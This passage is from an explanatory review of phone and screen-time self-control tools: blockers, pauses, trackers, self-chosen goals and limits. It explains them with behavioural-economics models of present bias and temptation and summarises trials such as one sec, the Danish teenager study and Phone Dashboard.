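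A pause may also help for a reason unrelated to discounting. Lyngs and colleagues apply the distinction between impulsive system 1 and deliberate system 2 to habits such as checking for notifications. A person who opened an app without thinking may need only a moment to remember that they meant to do something else. A short pause would therefore help even someone with no present bias, so its success is not good evidence for hyperbolic discounting.

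### The trade-off with flexibility

A lock that stops someone from scrolling on an ordinary evening also shuts them out when they really need the phone. Suppose it avoids a loss of 5 on ordinary days (the later harm of 15 minus the pleasure of 10) but costs 40 on days of real need. If q is the share of days with a real need, the lock is worthwhile when

5(1 − q) > 40q,

which means that such days must be rarer than 1 in 9. If a delay avoids the same loss but costs only 4 on a day of need, it is worthwhile as long as those days make up less than 5 in 9.

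The comparison flatters the delay, which may not stop every bad session. If it stops only half of them, it is worthwhile when fewer than about 38% of days involve a real need. The lock is then the better choice only if such days are rarer than about 1 in 15. Someone who needs their phone unexpectedly twice a month should still prefer the delay, even though it fails half the time. ("Need" here means access to the blocked apps. Most people can avoid much of the cost by letting calls through.)

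*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies this trade-off more generally. In its model, a person divides a budget between spending now and saving for later, and their need to spend now varies. If that need never varied, they would do best to fix both amounts in advance. If an outsider could check the need, a contract could allow extra spending when it was justified. But only the person knows how much they need, and when the time comes they are tempted to spend too much whatever the need.

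The same reasoning can apply to an evening that someone divides between the phone and sleep. Suppose the need for the phone is θ(l) on ordinary days and θ(h) on busy ones. Amador and colleagues show that if β is no greater than θ(l)/θ(h), the best rule allows the same amount of phone time on both. If the need is 1.25 times as great on busy days, the ratio is 0.8, and a user with a β of 0.6 should set one limit for every day, because any extra allowance would be too tempting to use on ordinary days as well. If the need is twice as great, the ratio is 0.5, and the same user's rule should allow more time on busy days.

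When need varies continuously, the best rule always gives people the same amount once their need passes a certain level. Under some conditions on how need varies, a minimum level of saving is enough. The phone equivalent is a daily cap with free use below it. Under other conditions, the best rule may include options that waste part of the budget, much as a fine would. This result gives some support to caps over complete blocks, but it does not show that a cap is best for everyone.

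### Tools that let the user switch

Designers of blockers face the same trade-off. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) contrasts Apple's Screen Time, where a user can tap "Ignore Limit", with Freedom, a program that blocks websites with no override. People easily get around Screen Time, while Freedom can frustrate them until they abandon it. Lukoff and colleagues also surveyed 606 American YouTube users and found that only about a third of the changes people wanted were to watch less. About half were to watch different things, such as fewer comedy videos and more educational ones, which a time limit doesn't encourage.

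An "adaptable commitment interface" lets the user change how strongly it restrains them. The SwitchTube app, for example, has a Focus Mode that opens on a search box and an Explore Mode that opens on recommendations. In a three-week trial, 46 people spent a week with each mode and a week with a version that let them switch between the two. The switchable version gave them a greater sense of agency, more satisfaction and a better match between their viewing and their goals. They liked being able to start with a search and explore afterwards.

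This is surprising if present bias alone causes the problem. The recommendations are one tap away, so a user who finds them tempting should switch immediately. One explanation is that the temptation depends partly on what is on the screen. Bryan and colleagues make a similar point about Bernheim and Rangel's theory, in which environmental cues trigger temptation. Someone who overspends at the mall may do better committing to stay away than committing to a budget. But the trial is weak evidence for this explanation, because it was small and people can feel more in control without sticking to their plans more often.

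### The cost of resisting temptation

In the β–δ model, a blocker does nothing for a person who would have put the phone down anyway. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001), however, argues that removing a temptation can help even someone who would resist it, because resisting takes effort. For example, suppose someone wants a vegetarian lunch but will crave a hamburger if it is on the menu. They would be better off at a vegetarian restaurant, even if they would resist the hamburger elsewhere.

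Each option x has a value u(x), judged in advance, and a temptation value v(x). The value of having a set of options A is

U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where each maximum is taken over the options in A. The person chooses whatever has the highest u + v. They also pay a cost of self-control, equal to the difference in v between the most tempting option and the one they choose.

Suppose u and v are both 0 for going to sleep, and u is −5 for scrolling. The table compares a weaker temptation with a stronger one.

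| | Scrolling has a v of 4 | Scrolling has a v of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| u + v for scrolling | −1 | +1 |
| Choice | Sleep | Scroll |
| Value with the phone at hand | −4 | −5 |
| Value with the phone locked away | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from the lock | 4 | 5 |

The person in the middle column never scrolls, so the lock would not reduce their screen time, but it would help them almost as much as it helps the person who gives in. If the theory is right, experiments that measure only the reduction in use underestimate how much blockers help. For example, a two-hour limit could help someone who always stops after one hour but finds it hard to stop.

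In this theory, a partial block may not help, because only the most tempting option available affects how hard self-control is. A person who deletes Instagram but keeps an even more tempting app gains nothing. Gul and Pesendorfer chose this assumption for simplicity and acknowledge that temptations might add up instead. Their example of a vegetarian restaurant has a similar problem, since the restaurant still serves an unhealthy dessert.

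Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices*, looked for such people in a laboratory. Participants had a tedious task to do, and the temptation was to read a story during it. They first said whether they wanted access to the story. A random draw then decided whether they got their preference, so some people who preferred not to have access had it anyway. Between a quarter and a third of participants wanted the story out of reach although they expected to resist it, and virtually all of those who were given access anyway did resist.

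These people had predicted that they would resist, so they were not simply too pessimistic about themselves. The β–δ model does not account for them. It is unclear whether phone users feel the same strain, because ignoring a story for one session may be easier than ignoring one's own phone every evening.

### Personal rules

People can also commit themselves without a device. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, argues that willpower comes from treating a single choice as one of a series. If the person in the bedtime example (k = 0.2 per hour) had to make the same choice for several nights at once, the values at 11 pm on the first night would be as follows.

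| Nights in the bundle | Scrolling every night | Rested every morning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 11.7 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 13.3 | 12.6 |
| 7 | 14.5 | 14.8 |
| 14 | 16.0 | 17.7 |

Scrolling is ahead by 2.9 on the first night. On each later night both rewards are far away, so sleep is ahead by 0.9 on the second night and by a little less on each night after that. By the seventh night these advantages add up to slightly more than 2.9, so the person prefers to sleep every night.

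Ainslie argues that bundling works much better with hyperbolic curves than with β–δ ones, because distant rewards keep more of their value. That advantage depends on how steeply people discount the future in general. His comparison uses a δ so low that each reward is worth only a tenth as much as the one before. If δ is 1, as in the late-night session, bundling works even faster. Tonight's session is worth +1 and tomorrow's is worth −3, so a bundle of just two nights is worth −2, which is enough to make the person skip both. Ainslie would reply that people have to learn the patience that a δ close to 1 implies, partly by bundling their choices.

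Ainslie describes an experiment by Kirby and Guastello in which students chose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones on five occasions. Those who had to choose for all five at once waited for the larger reward much more often than those who chose each time. The same happened with slices of pizza. Rats also became more patient about sugar water when one choice settled three trials, in an experiment by Ainslie and Monterosso, so the effect doesn't require a moral code or an understanding of resolutions.

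Outside the laboratory, though, people don't have to choose for seven nights at once. They can scroll tonight and plan to sleep on the other six. Ainslie argues that people treat tonight as a test case. If they give in now, they lose confidence that they will hold out tomorrow, and that confidence is much of their reason to hold out tonight. He gives the example of a smoker trying to quit, who has a reason to refuse a cigarette only while her future smoking is in doubt. If an angel told her that she would smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she did now, she would have no reason to refuse. The same would be true if the angel promised that she would never smoke again after today.

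Kirby and Guastello told a third group of students, who chose separately each time, that their current choice was the best indication of how they would choose in future. These students were more patient than those who chose each time without being told this, but less patient than those who chose for all five occasions at once. This fits Ainslie's theory, although the students may have taken the remark as a hint about how they ought to choose. Ainslie admits that direct evidence for self-made rules is hard to get.

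Personal rules may explain why soft commitments sometimes work. Bryan and colleagues found little satisfactory theory about these commitments, since a label or a limit that people can ignore without penalty shouldn't change a purely economic calculation. But if a user has made a rule of respecting their time limit, tapping "Ignore Limit" makes them less confident that they will respect it tomorrow.

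A rule of this kind is fragile. In the seven-night example, scrolling is worth 2.9 more than not scrolling tonight, and the later nights are worth just over 3.1 in total. The person will therefore scroll unless giving in tonight would reduce the chance of keeping to the rule on later nights by about 91 percentage points or more. With 14 nights at stake, a reduction of about 63 points is enough. Anyone who can convince themselves that tonight is a special case stops counting the later nights, and is back to choosing between 10 for scrolling and 7.1 for not scrolling.

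People can always find a reason to make an exception to a rule. Ainslie describes an alcoholic who reasons that a drink on New Year's Eve won't affect the rest of the year, but the same might be true of her birthday, someone else's birthday, or Saturdays. He thinks such exceptions are why people give up smoking or drinking more often than they keep weight off. There is a clear line between smoking and not smoking, but everyone has to eat, and one diet is easy to swap for another. Phones are more like food, since few people can give them up entirely. "No phone in the bedroom" is a better rule than "less scrolling at night" because the person can tell at once when they have broken it.

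## Activity trackers, feedback and usage goals

People can follow a rule such as "no phone in the bedroom" without measuring anything, but to follow "an hour a day at most" they need to know how long they have been scrolling. Activity trackers record this time automatically. RescueTime does this on computers, and Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing do it on phones. All three can do more than track use, but tracking alone doesn't make any app harder to open.

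### What information can change

The partly naive user in the earlier late-night example (pleasure 10, later harm 15, true β 0.6, believed β 0.8) wrongly expects to put the phone down. If a tracker shows them that they kept scrolling almost every night last month, and they conclude that their β is 0.6, their forecast becomes correct. But the session is still worth +1 to them at eleven at night, so they scroll anyway.

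Their opinion of blockers does change. Judged in advance, the session is worth −3, so preventing it is worth 3. When they expected to resist, they saw nothing to prevent, so a blocker that took 1 unit of effort to set up looked like a waste. Now that they expect to give in, the benefit of the blocker looks three times as large as the effort.

A tracker can also correct a mistake about the harm. Suppose a user thinks a session lasts 45 minutes when it lasts an hour, and so puts the harm at 12 instead of 15. Learning the truth lowers the session's value that night from +2.8 to +1, so they still scroll. The information stops them only if the corrected harm is above about 16.7. A user who had put the harm at 18, however, would have gone to bed without the tracker but stays up to scroll after learning that the harm is only 15.

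Information may help more in two situations. In Bao's model, people open the app because they don't foresee that one clip leads to sixty, so a tracker that taught them this could keep them from opening it. A display that stays on the screen might also make scrolling less pleasant. If the display lowers the pleasure of the session by more than 1, the user stops. Outside these situations, the theory predicts that information will help naive users choose better tools but do little at the moment of temptation.

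### How badly people misjudge their own use

Goetzen, Wang and colleagues, in *Likes and Fragments*, compared 255 TikTok users' estimates of their time on the app with TikTok's logs. The users generally overestimated their time, and their estimates did not correlate with the logged time. People who liked more videos gave higher estimates, while those who split their use into more sessions gave lower and more accurate estimates.

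Total phone use is also hard to estimate, at least for adults. In *Agreement between self-reported and objectively measured smartphone use among adolescents and adults*, the intraclass correlation between estimates and logs was 0.65 for adolescents and 0.18 for adults, where 1 means perfect agreement. The errors also differ between apps. In the two-week study *In my defense, only three hours on Instagram* (2025), 25 people often underestimated their time on social media and productivity apps but overestimated their time on entertainment apps.

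These errors concern past use, while naivety is a mistaken forecast of future use. Someone who scrolled for two hours yesterday can believe it was three and still wrongly expect to scroll for only one tomorrow. An accurate record may not fully correct the forecast. Participants in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues slightly underestimated their future use even after a reminder of their recent use. For people who have been overestimating, the record is also good news, because it shows they used less than they thought.

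### Trials of feedback

The cleanest test of feedback is a three-week experiment with 60 people, reported in *Self-report vs. objective data. What impact of monitoring on smartphone use regulation?* (Josset, Mazengani and Ragot, 2022). Everyone estimated their phone use each day, but only the treatment group then saw the real figures. The treatment group's estimates improved. They spent less time on some apps whose use they had underestimated and more on others whose use they had overestimated. The theory predicts this if people act on corrected beliefs, and it means better information need not reduce total use.

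Other studies found no reduction. Zimmermann (2021), in *Your Screen-Time App Is Keeping Track*, followed 242 people who turned on their phones' trackers. They became better at estimating their screen time, but it did not fall. In Zimmermann's later essay, *Why We Prefer Awareness Over Action in the Attention Economy*, 48% of the participating university students said that tracking had not changed their behavior.

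Zimmermann and Sobolev (2023) used self-monitoring as the control condition in an experiment with 112 people, described in *Digital Strategies for Screen Time Reduction*. An earlier version, *Digital Nudges for Screen Time Reduction* (2021), reports that the experiment lasted three weeks and that students who only tracked their use did not reduce it. Neither version compared these students with people who had no tracker, so tracking could still have prevented a rise.

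Warnings do not seem to help much either. Loid, Täht and Rozgonjuk (2020) had two groups track their phone use for three weeks. One group then set up notifications about excessive use, based on their own patterns, while the other kept tracking without them. Over the next month, the notifications reduced neither screen time nor how often people checked their phones. The study had only 73 participants across three groups, including one that did not track, so it could easily have missed a reduction of 10 or 20 minutes a day.

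Feedback also cannot work if people don't look at it. Collins, Cox and colleagues (2014), in *Social Networking Use and RescueTime*, asked 30 students to install RescueTime on all their devices. After a week, one group received a text message every weekday asking how long they had spent on social networks the day before. A second group had to predict the next day's use, and a third received no messages. Two weeks later, neither the students' social network use nor the accuracy of their estimates had changed. Participants had looked at their RescueTime data for an average of 61 seconds in total.

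In an earlier study with a similar design, participants spent more than four times as long looking at their feedback. Their estimates improved and they felt less stressed, but they spent just as much time on social networks. Many of them knew the researcher, which may have made them more diligent. The team interviewed RescueTime users for *Barriers to engagement with a personal informatics productivity tool* (2014) and concluded that the tool's data were not salient or credible enough, lacked context and came without advice on what to do.

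The main positive result comes from a display that users could not overlook. In *‘Don’t Waste My Time’*, Whittaker, Kalnikaite and colleagues (2016) built meTime, a small window that stays visible on a computer and shows how the user has divided the last 30 minutes between programs. Sixty-one students and office workers spent two days with the window and two without, and half of them started with the window.

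| Minutes a day | Without meTime | With meTime |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 28 | 16 |
| Email | 69 | 49 |
| Web browsing | 158 | 124 |
| Productivity programs | 55 | 57 |
| All computer use | 788 | 569 |

In a second study, 34 students using meTime also spent less time on Facebook and email, but their total use fell by only 10%, compared with 28% in the first. Time in productivity programs stayed the same in both studies.

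The meTime window was on the screen when people were tempted, and one participant stopped visiting "inappropriate" sites because it felt like being watched. The window seems to have acted more as a small immediate penalty than as a correction to people's forecasts. Two days is also too short to show whether people get used to it. The logs did not cover phones, so some of the Facebook use may have moved there. They also recorded an average of 13 hours of computer use a day without meTime, which suggests that they included time when nobody was at the keyboard.

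Together, these trials support the prediction that information does little in the moment unless it is hard to ignore. They give less support to the prediction that information leads people to better tools. In the second meTime study, students became less confident that they had good strategies for staying on task, which is some sign that they corrected their forecasts. But few students in Zimmermann's field study used the controls on their phones, even after tracking had made them more aware of their usage. In a separate online experiment, 139 people preferred trackers to blockers and nudges, although they rated trackers as less effective. This preference was strongest among those most dependent on their phones.

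Zimmermann suggests that tracking can feel like progress and so take the place of change. Present bias may also explain why people track their use without changing it. Setting up a blocker takes effort now and helps later, so a person can always plan to do it tomorrow. *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021) reports that users weaken their behavior-change programs over time but expect to strengthen them again very soon.

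### Chosen and assigned goals

A usage goal gives people something to compare their recorded use against. *Self-selected goals outperform assigned goals in reducing mobile phone usage* (Sachdeva et al., 2026) describes a trial with 149 people. Nield (2026) reports the average changes in daily screen time in *This Simple Trick Could Finally Help You Cut Down on Phone Time*.

| Group | People | Goal | Payment for each day on target | Change over 35 days | Change over the next 28 days, without payment |
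|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen goal | 55 | 10%, 20% or 30% less | Yes | −49 minutes | −16 minutes |
| Assigned goal | 62 | 14% less | Yes | −23 minutes | −11 minutes |
| Control | 32 | None | No | +11 minutes | +2 minutes |

According to the trial's protocol, *Self-Selected Versus Assigned Target to Reduce Smartphone Use and Improve Mental Health* (Sharma, Somasundaram and Sachdeva, 2024), the participants were students and employees at an Indian business school. They earned 50 rupees, about $0.61, for each day they met their target. The assigned goal was the average of the goals the first group had chosen, so both groups aimed for the same average reduction. Everyone, including the control group, sent in weekly screenshots from Digital Wellbeing and received reminders about the benefits of using their phones less.

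The effect of choosing a goal is the easiest to isolate, because the two groups with goals were otherwise treated the same. People who chose their own goal cut their use by 26 minutes a day more than people with an assigned one. After the payments stopped, the difference was only 5 minutes, which could easily be chance in groups this small.

The trial cannot separate the effects of the goal and the payment because no group had only one of them. Together, the goal and payment reduced use by 34 minutes a day compared with the control group when researchers assigned the goal, and by 60 minutes when participants chose it. After the payments stopped, these differences shrank to 13 and 18 minutes. The payment may therefore have caused most of the reduction, although people may also have dropped their goals because the program was over.

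The effect of monitoring is also unclear because the researchers could see everyone's phone use. Use rose slightly in the control group, so screenshots and reminders were evidently not enough to bring it down, but it might have risen further without monitoring.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that choosing a goal may help simply because people pick one they can reach. But some participants seem to have wanted a commitment. The payment was the same for every goal, so someone interested only in the money should have chosen 10%. The average of 14% implies that more than half chose 10%, while roughly a fifth to two fifths chose a harder goal and made their own money harder to earn. They resemble the data-entry workers in India who chose a contract that could only lower their pay. The payments did little to counter present bias, because participants did not receive them until the 35 days were over.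 With a β of 0.75, a payment of $0.61 due weeks later feels like $0.46 to someone deciding whether to use their phone now.

Other studies suggest that goals can help without money. In Zimmermann and Sobolev's experiment, people who committed to time limits reduced their screen time gradually, though by less than people who turned their screens grey. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues, 2020) found that reminders of their goals helped Facebook users stay on task. A Rutgers University trial listed on Syfrah, a website that republishes trial records, is designed to isolate the effect of payment. One group sets goals and reviews its phone use every day, another does the same and can also earn $8 for meeting the goal, and a third does none of these things.

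### The case for tracking oneself

People who track themselves often see the record as a way to find out what the problem is. Whittaker and colleagues left blocking out of meTime partly because people who don't know what distracts them cannot know what to block. Several participants drew their own conclusions from the data, some of which were clear personal rules. One student decided that breaks from work could no longer involve the computer, and another learned to recognise "trouble" websites and avoid them while studying.

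Others want to measure something the software doesn't track. In *Tracking Productivity For Personal Growth*, Potapov describes adapting RescueTime to record time spent on personal growth instead of work, and linking it to a real plant whose growth depended on that time.

Beeminder, a service with a following in the online rationality community, adds a financial penalty. Its users often describe their problem as *akrasia*, the Greek word for acting against one's own better judgment. A user might set a limit of five hours of social media a week and connect a tracker such as RescueTime. Beeminder plots the total on a graph and charges the user if the total exceeds the limit. The user can relax the limit, but the change takes effect only after a week, so the old limit still applies to someone who wants to scroll tonight.

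The argument for such a service is that it charges users for exceeding their limit instead of only reporting their usage. Automatic data also make it harder for users to fool themselves about whether they kept to the limit. But under a weekly limit, an hour of scrolling on the first night only reduces the remaining allowance, which the user will not miss until later in the week. A person with present bias will therefore tend to use up the allowance early, and the threat of a charge will restrain them mainly in the last few days. A daily limit would restrain them every night but leave less room for an unusual day.

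### Upkeep and the value of time

A tracker can become one more thing to check. Whittaker and colleagues interviewed 23 meTime users about its design. Eight found the permanent window distracting, and one said moving it out of the way was sometimes their only reason for going off task. Students who instead kept a diary by hand complained that logging was a task in itself.

The burden may be greatest for people who already struggle to manage their attention. *r/ADHD* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,379 posts about managing time around digital technology from an online forum for people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. It found that tools often required the same self-regulation they were supposed to support. People often felt guilty and blamed themselves when a tool stopped working for them. The study included only posts that described a difficulty, so it cannot show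 how common these experiences are.

A more basic objection is that trackers measure how much time people spend, not how worthwhile it was. Like the platform's own data, a tracker cannot distinguish a feed that is harder to put down from one that is more worthwhile. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Personal Productivity*, point out that productivity trackers also often rely on time spent in work-related programs. *Empowering students to achieve their device use goals* notes that studies of self-control tools, too, have mostly tested whether one tool reduces time on one device, while people's own goals are more subjective and may involve several devices.

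A tracker could instead ask users each morning which of yesterday's sessions they would rather have skipped. That would come closer to measuring a self-control problem, but it would also give users another daily task.

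## Trials of delays, time limits and blockers

A tracker leaves every app as easy to open as before. Researchers have tested trackers more often than stricter tools, which interrupt the user, slow the app down, cap its use or shut it off. *Digital Behavior Change Interventions for Digital Overuse*, a review of 32 studies, found ten that used self-monitoring, five that added friction and four that blocked or removed something.

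### Prompts that users can dismiss

The Wellspent app lets people set a time limit for the social media apps they find most problematic. When a session passes the limit, a full-screen reminder asks whether they want to quit or continue, and they can continue without penalty. In a three-week trial, researchers randomly assigned 35 iPhone users to the app and 35 to a control group. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports that people with the app spent significantly less time on their most problematic social media apps than the control group. App users also scored better on a measure of problematic smartphone use, but not on one of problematic social media use, and they felt no more confident in their self-control.

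Prompts from the platforms themselves may do less. TikTok's daily time-limit reminders seem to have had minimal effects on teenagers' use, according to the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025). The effects of prompts can also fade. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* tested features built into the iPhone and found that people's old pattern of use began to return after a few days. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) cites Shahu and colleagues' study of smartwatch prompts, in which screen time fell at first but the reduction shrank over two weeks.

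### A pause before the app opens

When someone taps an app they have chosen to use less, the app one sec shows a short message, makes them wait a few seconds and then lets them turn back. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 users for six weeks. On average, users turned back in 36% of their attempts to open an app, and by the end they made 37% fewer attempts than in the first week. Together, these two effects cut actual openings by 57%.

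That figure probably overstates the app's effect. It compares later attempts with those in the first week, not with the behavior of similar people without the app. People may install such an app when their use is unusually high, and some of them would have cut back anyway. Only users who opt in to a study supply data, so the sample may also be more motivated than most users. The one sec website lists Grüning as the company's lead scientist, and Riedel founded the company.

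To find out which parts of the app were effective, Grüning and colleagues ran a separate online experiment in which 500 people could watch short clips from social media. The option to turn back had the strongest effect. The wait also reduced how many clips people watched, but the message had no effect.

It is surprising that the exit button matters so much, because users can already close an app at any time. But the button makes stopping as easy as continuing when they have to press something either way. Autoplay makes continuing easier than stopping, because the next video plays unless the user stops it.

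### The Danish trial of waiting and planning

The Danish authority tested a modified version of one sec on 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17. For two weeks the app only recorded their social media use, which averaged 3 hours and 19 minutes a day. For the next four weeks, each teenager had one of three randomly assigned versions:

- The waiting group had to wait six seconds every time they opened a social media app, and then chose whether to go in.
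- The planning group had to say how long they meant to stay, from a default of one minute up to 45. When the time ran out, they could get more only by doing a small task, such as tracing a pattern on the screen, and setting a new limit.
- The reflection group had to say why they were opening the app and how they felt, but only every fifth time.

| Change from the first two weeks | Planning | Waiting |
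|---|---|---|
| Time on social media | −31% | −36% |
| Number of sessions | −38% | −59% |
| Average session length | +27% | +40% |
| Gap between last use at night and first use next day | +16.5 minutes | +14.8 minutes |

For someone who spends three hours a day on social media, the reductions come to 56 and 65 minutes. They appeared at once and lasted for all four weeks. (The changes in sessions and session length don't multiply to the change in time, presumably because the authority estimated each one separately.)

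The trial had no group without prompts. But the reflection group barely changed its use over the same weeks, so neither the season nor being monitored is likely to explain the reductions in the other two groups. The trial can't show that waiting works better than reflecting, because the reflection group saw its prompt only a fifth as often.

Heavy users cut back most, by 42% with waiting and 37% with planning. Planning also worked better for teenagers who scored high on a scale of social media addiction (38%, against 23% for low scorers) and for those with low self-control (36%, against 25%). Waiting reduced use by 30% to 40% whatever the teenager's scores.

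The teenagers had given up an hour a day, but they were as satisfied with social media as before and reported no change in well-being, feelings of connection or fear of missing out. They did not report feeling more in control either, although the waiting group was slightly less inclined to say they overused social media.

Some of the time saved was at night, but the trial did not measure sleep. A teenager who closed TikTok 15 minutes earlier may have spent the time on a game or a film. The software also recorded only the phone apps that participants had linked to it, so it would have missed any switch to a laptop.

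*Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, a preprint on the same experiment, describes the prompts as a way to restore decisions that habit has removed. The size of the effect fits that description. At the start, the 17-year-olds opened social media about 82 times a day for roughly three minutes each time, so a six-second wait would make a session about 3% longer. If that wait prevented more than half of all sessions, many of the prevented sessions must have been worth almost nothing to the teenagers even as they began.

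### Changing what Facebook shows

Lyngs and colleagues tested two changes to Facebook on 58 Oxford students who felt it often distracted them. One group typed in a reason each time they visited the site. A banner reminded them of that reason a few minutes later, and grew until they pressed a snooze button. Another group used Facebook without the newsfeed, the stream of posts on the front page. A control group got a white background instead of a light grey one, a change the researchers did not expect to matter. The changes lasted two weeks, with two weeks of ordinary use before and another two after.

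Both groups scrolled less, made shorter visits and found it easier to stay on task. Lyngs and colleagues report fewer visits and less total time only in the group that got goal reminders. Removing the feed seems to have changed what students did on the site more than how often they visited.

Students often found the reminders annoying, and some of those whose feed was removed worried about missing news. The logs covered only Facebook use in Chrome on a laptop, so students could have read the feed on a phone without being logged.

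### Limits that users set themselves

How much a limit helps depends on where a person sets it. Techno Sapiens' *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, an online newsletter article, describes an experiment with a five-minute task. Researchers had some participants choose a low limit of 10 to 40 seconds for a distracting site, and others a high limit of three to four minutes. The low-limit group spent less time on the site than people with no limit. The article suggests that people who ask themselves what is the most time they would accept spending on a site may end up spending more time there than they otherwise would have.

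Field experiments have mostly offered people a limit and let them decide whether to use it. Hoong (2021) recruited 629 people through Facebook and encouraged a random subset to adopt a soft limit on their phone, Facebook and Instagram use. The registry entry for a matching six-week trial, *The Behavioral Economics of Social Media*, reports that people set limits without being paid to and that the limits significantly reduced phone use. Participants also kept underestimating their time on social media.

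In *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing*, Acland and Chow (2018) gave players of an online game the option to limit their own play. About a quarter used it, mostly people who had been playing longer and more often than the rest. Offering the option shortened the average session by 2.8% and reduced the number of sessions by 6.1%, but players stayed with the game for 5.5% more weeks.

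These averages include the three quarters of players who never set a limit. If the limits affected only the players who set them, those players shortened their sessions by about 11% and played about 24% less often. Across all players, the figures imply about 9% less play per week but only about 4% less over a player's whole time with the game.

Acland and Chow suggest that limits made the game more rewarding, so players stayed longer. Players who play less each week may also take longer to get bored. Either way, the company lost little. In Bao's simulations of a drama app, by contrast, the platform lost more than viewers gained under every restriction.

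### How long an override should take

The 2020 Phone Dashboard experiment, in which limits cut use by an average of 22 minutes a day, also tested delays. Allcott and colleagues randomly divided the people with limits into five groups of about 230. In four groups, people who reached a limit could choose how many extra minutes to request. The extra time began immediately in one group and after 2, 5 or 20 minutes in the other three. The fifth group could not extend a limit until the next day.

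The theories of temptation make different predictions about these groups. If people treat the next three minutes as "now", a two-minute delay leaves part of the extra session tempting, while 5 and 20 minutes should work equally well. The hyperbolic curve in the bedtime example, which required a wait of more than two hours, implies that all four delays would fail. If people mostly overrun their limits out of habit, even the first group should cut back, because they have to stop and choose a number of minutes.

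The results by group do not appear to be public. In their June 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues say a paper on these results, written with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer, is forthcoming. They also call the right amount of friction an open question.

The published average combines all five groups, including the one that could override a limit at once, as users of Apple's Screen Time can. If limits of that kind had no effect, the other four groups must have cut their use by an average of about 27 minutes a day, which is a rough upper bound on their average reduction.

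Stricter limits did not noticeably drive people out of the study. Allcott and colleagues report in their appendix that between 93% and 95% of each group completed the final survey. But participants earned money for finishing and could switch the limits off permanently, as about 4% did, so these completion rates are less reassuring than they look.

### Rewards for leaving the phone alone

Pocket Points rewards students for ignoring their phones with points that local and online shops accept for discounts. A student opens the app in a university building and locks the phone, and the app adds points for every minute the phone stays locked. Students can also commit to a period of at least ten minutes and earn more points if they last the whole time. They can unlock the phone whenever they like and lose only the bonus.

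Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell (2023), in *From Distraction to Dedication*, recruited 1,000 undergraduates at Texas A&M University in 2017 and asked about half of them to download the app. The request raised the share who used it that semester by 19 percentage points. Students who received the request felt less distracted by their phones in class and more satisfied with their academic performance. Their grades were 0.05 to 0.07 points higher on a four-point scale, though these estimates are imprecise. In courses that earned them credit, the difference was 0.07 to 0.08 points and statistically significant.

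Since most students ignored the request, Aksoy and colleagues also estimate the effect on those who used the app because of it. They divide the difference in grades by the difference in app use, assuming that the request affected grades only through app use. The result is a gain of nearly half a grade point for using the app more than once a week. A gain this large from a discount app is hard to believe, and the division turns a small error in the difference in grades into a large one.

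The students seem to have used part of the benefit to study less. They studied significantly less on campus, perhaps because they had learned more in class. But the researchers had no record of phone use, and their data on everything except grades came from a survey that 724 of the 1,000 students completed.

The experiment is also weak evidence about self-control problems, because even a student who feels no temptation has a reason to lock their phone for a discount.

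### Blocking sites and mobile internet

In *Online Distractions, Website Blockers, and Economic Productivity*, Marotta and Acquisti (2017) tested blockers on people who do small paid tasks online. The researchers decided which distracting sites to block for one group. Another group got the same software but chose what to block and when. Only the imposed blocker raised workers' earnings.

Naive present bias would produce this result. But higher earnings don't show that the first group was better off. Some workers may have left the sites open because they preferred a slower day with breaks.

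Castelo and colleagues (2025) went further in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being*, asking 467 people to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and use the internet on a computer. Half started at once and the rest two weeks later, so the second group served as a comparison for the first.

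Phone use roughly halved, from a little over five hours a day to under three. Participants reported better mental health and well-being, and did better on a test of sustained attention. They spent more time seeing people in person, exercising and being outdoors, which partly explained the improvement.

Only about a quarter of participants kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days, even though they had volunteered for it. Participants knew what the study was for, which may have affected how they rated their own well-being but is less likely to explain better scores on an attention test.

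The study's best-known figure is that 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes. But 87.5% would do so by chance if each outcome were as likely to rise as to fall, independently of the others. The comparison between the two groups is much better evidence of an effect.

### Which tools work best

The trials measured different things against different baselines, so the percentages below do not rank the tools.

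| Tool | People | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause with an option to turn back | 280 users of one sec | Attempts in the first week | 57% fewer openings |
| Six-second wait | Danish teenagers | Their own earlier use | 36% less time |
| Limits in Phone Dashboard | 1,933 American adults | A random group without limits | 16% less time on six apps |
| Optional limits in a game | All players offered them | Players not offered them | 6.1% fewer sessions, 2.8% shorter |
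| Block on mobile internet | 467 volunteers | A random group who started later | Phone use roughly halved |

The 57% figure is a drop in app openings. In the Danish trial, sessions fell by 59% but time fell by only 36%, because the remaining sessions were longer. If one sec's users behaved the same way, their time on the apps fell by much less than 57%.

The effect of limits looks small partly because it includes people who were offered a limit but did not set one. All the Danish teenagers got prompts after the first two weeks. Ahmed and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that strong lockouts reduce use more than notifications do, but often frustrate users.

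The longest of these trials followed people for 12 weeks, and the effect of limits had shrunk only slightly by then. The Danish results held for four weeks and the one sec results for six. All of these effects were measured while the tool was still switched on. *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025) points out that extra effort can look effective in a study that requires people to put up with it, but achieve nothing if they would not keep the tool in daily life.

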